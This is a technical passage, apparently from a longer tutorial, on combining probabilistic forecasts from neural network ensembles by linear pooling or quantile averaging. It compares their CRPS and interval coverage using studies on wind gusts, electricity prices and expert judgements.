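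Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecast distribution, whatever the outcome turns out to be. The usual aim is the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures both properties at once:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, dz$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, the CRPS is the absolute error.

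A well-calibrated probability forecast can still be poor. Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*, included a naive method that repeats an earlier day's price and adds past errors to it. Its 90 per cent intervals passed a coverage test for 23 of the 24 hours, more than any neural forecast did, but its CRPS was over two and a half times as high as theirs.

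Neither combination can have a worse CRPS than the average run. For the pool, the ambiguity identity applies at every $z$, with $F_m(z)$ as the forecast and the indicator as the outcome:

$$\text{CRPS}(\bar F, y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{CRPS}(F_m, y) - \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(F_m(z) - \bar F(z)\big)^2 dz$$

The pool's expected CRPS therefore approaches its limit exactly as $1/M$. For quantile averaging, the guarantee holds because the CRPS is also an average of convex losses on the separate quantiles.

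The table gives scores for the two-run example when outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 or 2. Coverage is the share of outcomes inside the 90 per cent interval.

| Forecast | CRPS, variance 1 | Coverage | CRPS, variance 2 | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 0.835 | 74% | 1.042 | 65% |
| Linear pool | 0.592 | 98% | 0.799 | 89% |
| Quantile average | 0.564 | 90% | 0.818 | 76% |

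Each method does better in one comparison. The difference in CRPS between them is small compared with the gain over a single run, but their coverage differs a lot.

When forecasts come as $N$ samples $x_i$, the score becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i - x_j|$$

*Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) gives this form. A common variant corrects for the finite number of samples but assumes they are independent draws from one distribution. Samples from several seeds break that assumption, because those from the same network share that network's deviation. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes a weather model with several seeds, uses the uncorrected score for this reason.

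### When the pool is too wide

Gneiting and Ranjan prove that pooling different calibrated forecasts always gives a forecast that is too wide, meaning that the variance of $\bar F(y)$ is below 1/12. This happens because $\bar F(y)$ is the average of the runs' values $F_m(y)$. If each of those has a variance of 1/12 and they are not identical, their average has a smaller variance. The same widening can improve overconfident forecasts, and Wang and colleagues report that Hora (2004) found this both in theory and in data. They also warn that choosing diverse forecasts can improve the combined point forecast but harm the pooled distribution.

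For runs that differ only in seed, we can calculate how overconfident they must be for the pool to be the better choice. Suppose every run forecasts a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean of $M$ runs with seed variance $V$ has an expected squared error of $A + V/M$, so the combined distribution should have that variance. Quantile averaging gives a variance of $\sigma^2$, and the pool gives $\sigma^2 + (1-1/M)V$ on average. The table uses ten runs with $A = 0.34$ and $V = 0.06$, as in earlier examples, so a single run has an expected MSE of 0.40.

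| Variance each run forecasts | Quantile average | Linear pool | Correct variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 (correct for a single run) | 0.400 | 0.454 | 0.346 |
| 0.34 | 0.340 | 0.394 | 0.346 |
| 0.29 | 0.290 | 0.344 | 0.346 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.304 | 0.346 |

If the runs are calibrated, the quantile average is somewhat too wide, because each run's variance includes seed error that averaging has mostly removed. The pool is wider still, because it adds the seed variance a second time. The quantile average is nearly right when each run's variance covers noise and shared errors but not seed error. The pool is closer to the right width than the quantile average once the runs' variance falls below about 0.32.

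Overfitted networks tend to be overconfident, because their uncertainty estimates are based on their errors on the training data, which are smaller than their errors on new data. Training ensemble members for longer than a single network, as advised earlier, therefore makes the pool more attractive.

Schulz and colleagues also tested an adjusted form of quantile averaging, which can correct the width:

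$$Q(p) = a + w\sum_{m=1}^{M} Q_m(p)$$

Schulz and colleagues choose the shift $a$ and the weight $w$ to minimise the CRPS on validation data. With $a = 0$ and $w = 1/M$, the result is the ordinary quantile average. A larger $w$ widens the distribution but also moves it, and $a$ can undo that movement. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) lists several corrections for the pool, including one that passes the pooled probabilities through a beta distribution's curve. Schulz and colleagues consider such corrections more complex and computationally demanding than theirs.

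### The comparison by Schulz, Köhler and Lerch

Schulz and colleagues compared five ways of combining forecasts: the pool, the plain quantile average, and quantile averages with a fitted shift, a fitted weight or both. They tested these on 378,833 cases of wind data, two simulated datasets of 7,000 cases, and nine public benchmarks with between 308 and 45,730 cases. Most of the benchmarks are ordinary regression problems, not time series.

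Each network output a normal distribution, a flexible quantile function built from Bernstein polynomials, or a histogram. Seven methods supplied the ensemble members. Three were retraining with new seeds, bagging, and BatchEnsemble, which trains members that share most of their weights. The other four draw all the members from one trained network, three by applying dropout when it forecasts and one by learning a distribution for each weight. Ensembles had 2 to 20 members.

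Two of the examples they examined fit the calculation above. On a benchmark with 8,192 cases, members drawn from one network were overconfident with normal and histogram outputs. Quantile averaging made the forecasts calibrated, while the pool made them too wide. On a benchmark with only 506 cases, bagged networks with normal or Bernstein output were strongly overconfident. The pool made their forecasts calibrated and gave the best CRPS, while quantile averaging reduced the overconfidence only slightly. Forecasts from the bagged histogram networks were already too wide, and both methods widened them further.

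Across all datasets, the pool and the plain quantile average each scored better about equally often with normal and Bernstein outputs. With histograms, quantile averaging scored better in three cases out of four. It also tended to do better on larger datasets, though the pool did better on two of the benchmarks and on the smallest dataset. Fitting both the shift and the weight gave the best score most often, especially with plenty of data or with members drawn from one network. The fitted versions also varied more and sometimes scored worst in small ensembles.

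Ensembles of two members achieved almost half of the possible improvement in CRPS, and ensembles of eight achieved about 90 per cent. The $1/M$ rule predicts 53 and 92 per cent, because the study compared each ensemble with the best score at any size up to 20. Schulz and colleagues recommend about ten members, combined using the pool if they are overconfident and quantile averaging otherwise. Plain retraining with new seeds generally seemed to score best, though they did not set out to rank the ways of making an ensemble.

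*Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (Schulz and Lerch, 2022), an earlier version of the study, used only ensembles whose runs differed in seed, and quantifies the gains. For the simulated data, it measures how much of the CRPS gap between the average run and a perfect forecaster, which knows how the data were generated, each method closes. In a linear simulation with normal noise, the runs with normal output were already well calibrated. Quantile averaging closed up to 12.5 per cent of the gap and the pool at most 2.5 per cent. In a nonlinear simulation with skewed noise, every method closed up to 16 per cent of the gap for Bernstein output. With normal output, which can't represent the skew, the pool did better than quantile averaging.

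Schulz and Lerch trained 100 runs of each network type to forecast real wind gusts in Germany. The pool lowered the CRPS by up to 1.6 per cent relative to the average run, and quantile averaging lowered it further. These percentages are smaller than the simulated ones partly because they are relative to the whole CRPS, which includes the part due to unpredictable weather. The fitted shift made the forecasts more biased on average because gusts were somewhat weaker in the test data than in the validation data, but the versions with the shift still had the best CRPS.

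### Electricity prices, and a warning from human experts

Marcjasz and colleagues forecast the next day's hourly German electricity prices over 554 test days. They tuned a network four times for each of two output distributions: the normal, and Johnson's SU, a four-parameter distribution that allows skew and heavy tails. The four networks for each distribution therefore differ in their settings as well as their seeds. The last two columns show for how many of the 24 hours of the day a test did not reject the intervals' coverage.

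| Output and combination | CRPS | 50% intervals | 90% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, linear pool | 1.351 | 2 | 6 |
| Normal, quantile average | 1.348 | 13 | 20 |
| Johnson's SU, linear pool | 1.304 | 1 | 4 |
| Johnson's SU, quantile average | 1.299 | 14 | 13 |

As in the two-run example, the CRPS barely separates the methods, but coverage does. An analyst who needs reliable intervals should check coverage directly.

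In the study by Marcjasz and colleagues, the four tuned versions of a network had errors within 2 per cent of one another during tuning, but their CRPS on test data differed by up to 10 per cent. They report that the combinations were consistently better than any of the networks in them, so in this study no method of selecting one network could have beaten combining them. *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (2023) reports both the best single run and the average of four. An averaged network was among the best methods in every year, though linear quantile regression did significantly better in turbulent periods.

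Evidence from human experts is less favourable to quantile averaging. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, applied it to expert judgements from 49 studies. A test at the 5 per cent level rejected the calibration of the result in 28 of them, when chance alone would explain two or three. Experts are often overconfident and know different things, so their disagreement contains information about the outcome that quantile averaging discards. Schulz and colleagues limit their case for quantile averaging to ensembles whose runs share a model and a dataset and differ only in seed. They suggest that the pool may be preferable for combining different models because it can keep several peaks, one for each scenario.

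Both methods are sensitive to failed runs. If one run in ten is 3 units too high, quantile averaging moves the whole distribution up by 0.3, and the linear pool leaves a tenth of its probability around the failed run's forecast. Taking the median at each level reduces the effect of failed runs, as it does for point forecasts. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that, under certain conditions, medians of probabilities and medians of quantiles give the same result. For independent, calibrated experts, the median is also better calibrated than the linear pool.

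### What disagreement between seeds measures

If the runs give only point forecasts, their spread measures only how much the forecast depends on the seed. It omits the noise in the outcome and any error that all the runs share, so it is not a substitute for a forecast interval.

In the example with $A = 0.34$ and $V = 0.06$, the standard deviation of the runs around their centre is 0.24, while that of the errors of a ten-run mean is 0.59. If forecasts and errors are normally distributed, an interval of the mean plus or minus 1.64 seed standard deviations would cover 90 per cent of new runs' forecasts but only about 51 per cent of outcomes. For the recurrent networks that forecast the S&P 500, described earlier, the same calculation gives a coverage of 14 per cent of outcomes. Training more runs makes the estimate of $V$ more precise but doesn't bring the interval closer to the width needed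 to cover 90 per cent of outcomes.

Networks that output distributions do better, since each run also estimates the noise. Researchers often split the pool's variance into the average variance of the runs, called aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the outcome), and the variance between their means, called epistemic uncertainty (ignorance about the right model). But if all the runs are biased by $b$ and the noise variance is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the variance that best fits their errors is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + b^2$, so the split counts the bias as noise. *Position* (2025) demonstrates this on artificial data with almost no noise, where the ensemble greatly overestimated the noise and its members disagreed little despite their shared bias. The total variance may still be about right for data like the training data, but it can't account for a bias that appears only later.

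*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found a similar problem in networks for linked data, such as readings from road-traffic sensors. Separately trained networks learned nearly the same function and disagreed by far less than the estimated noise. When the inputs shifted, the networks made larger errors but still agreed, and the ensemble improved the log-likelihood score by less than 3 per cent. On the traffic data, a different type of model that allowed for much more epistemic uncertainty scored better.

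Wide disagreement between runs is still a useful warning, because the ambiguity identity implies that such runs are inaccurate on average, but close agreement doesn't imply that they are accurate. To build a prediction interval from point forecasts, a forecaster can collect the mean forecast's errors at past origins, separately for each horizon, and add their quantiles to the new forecast. Those errors include the noise, the errors shared by all runs and the remaining seed variance $V/M$. The method works as long as the errors come from dates that the networks didn't train on and the future resembles those dates.
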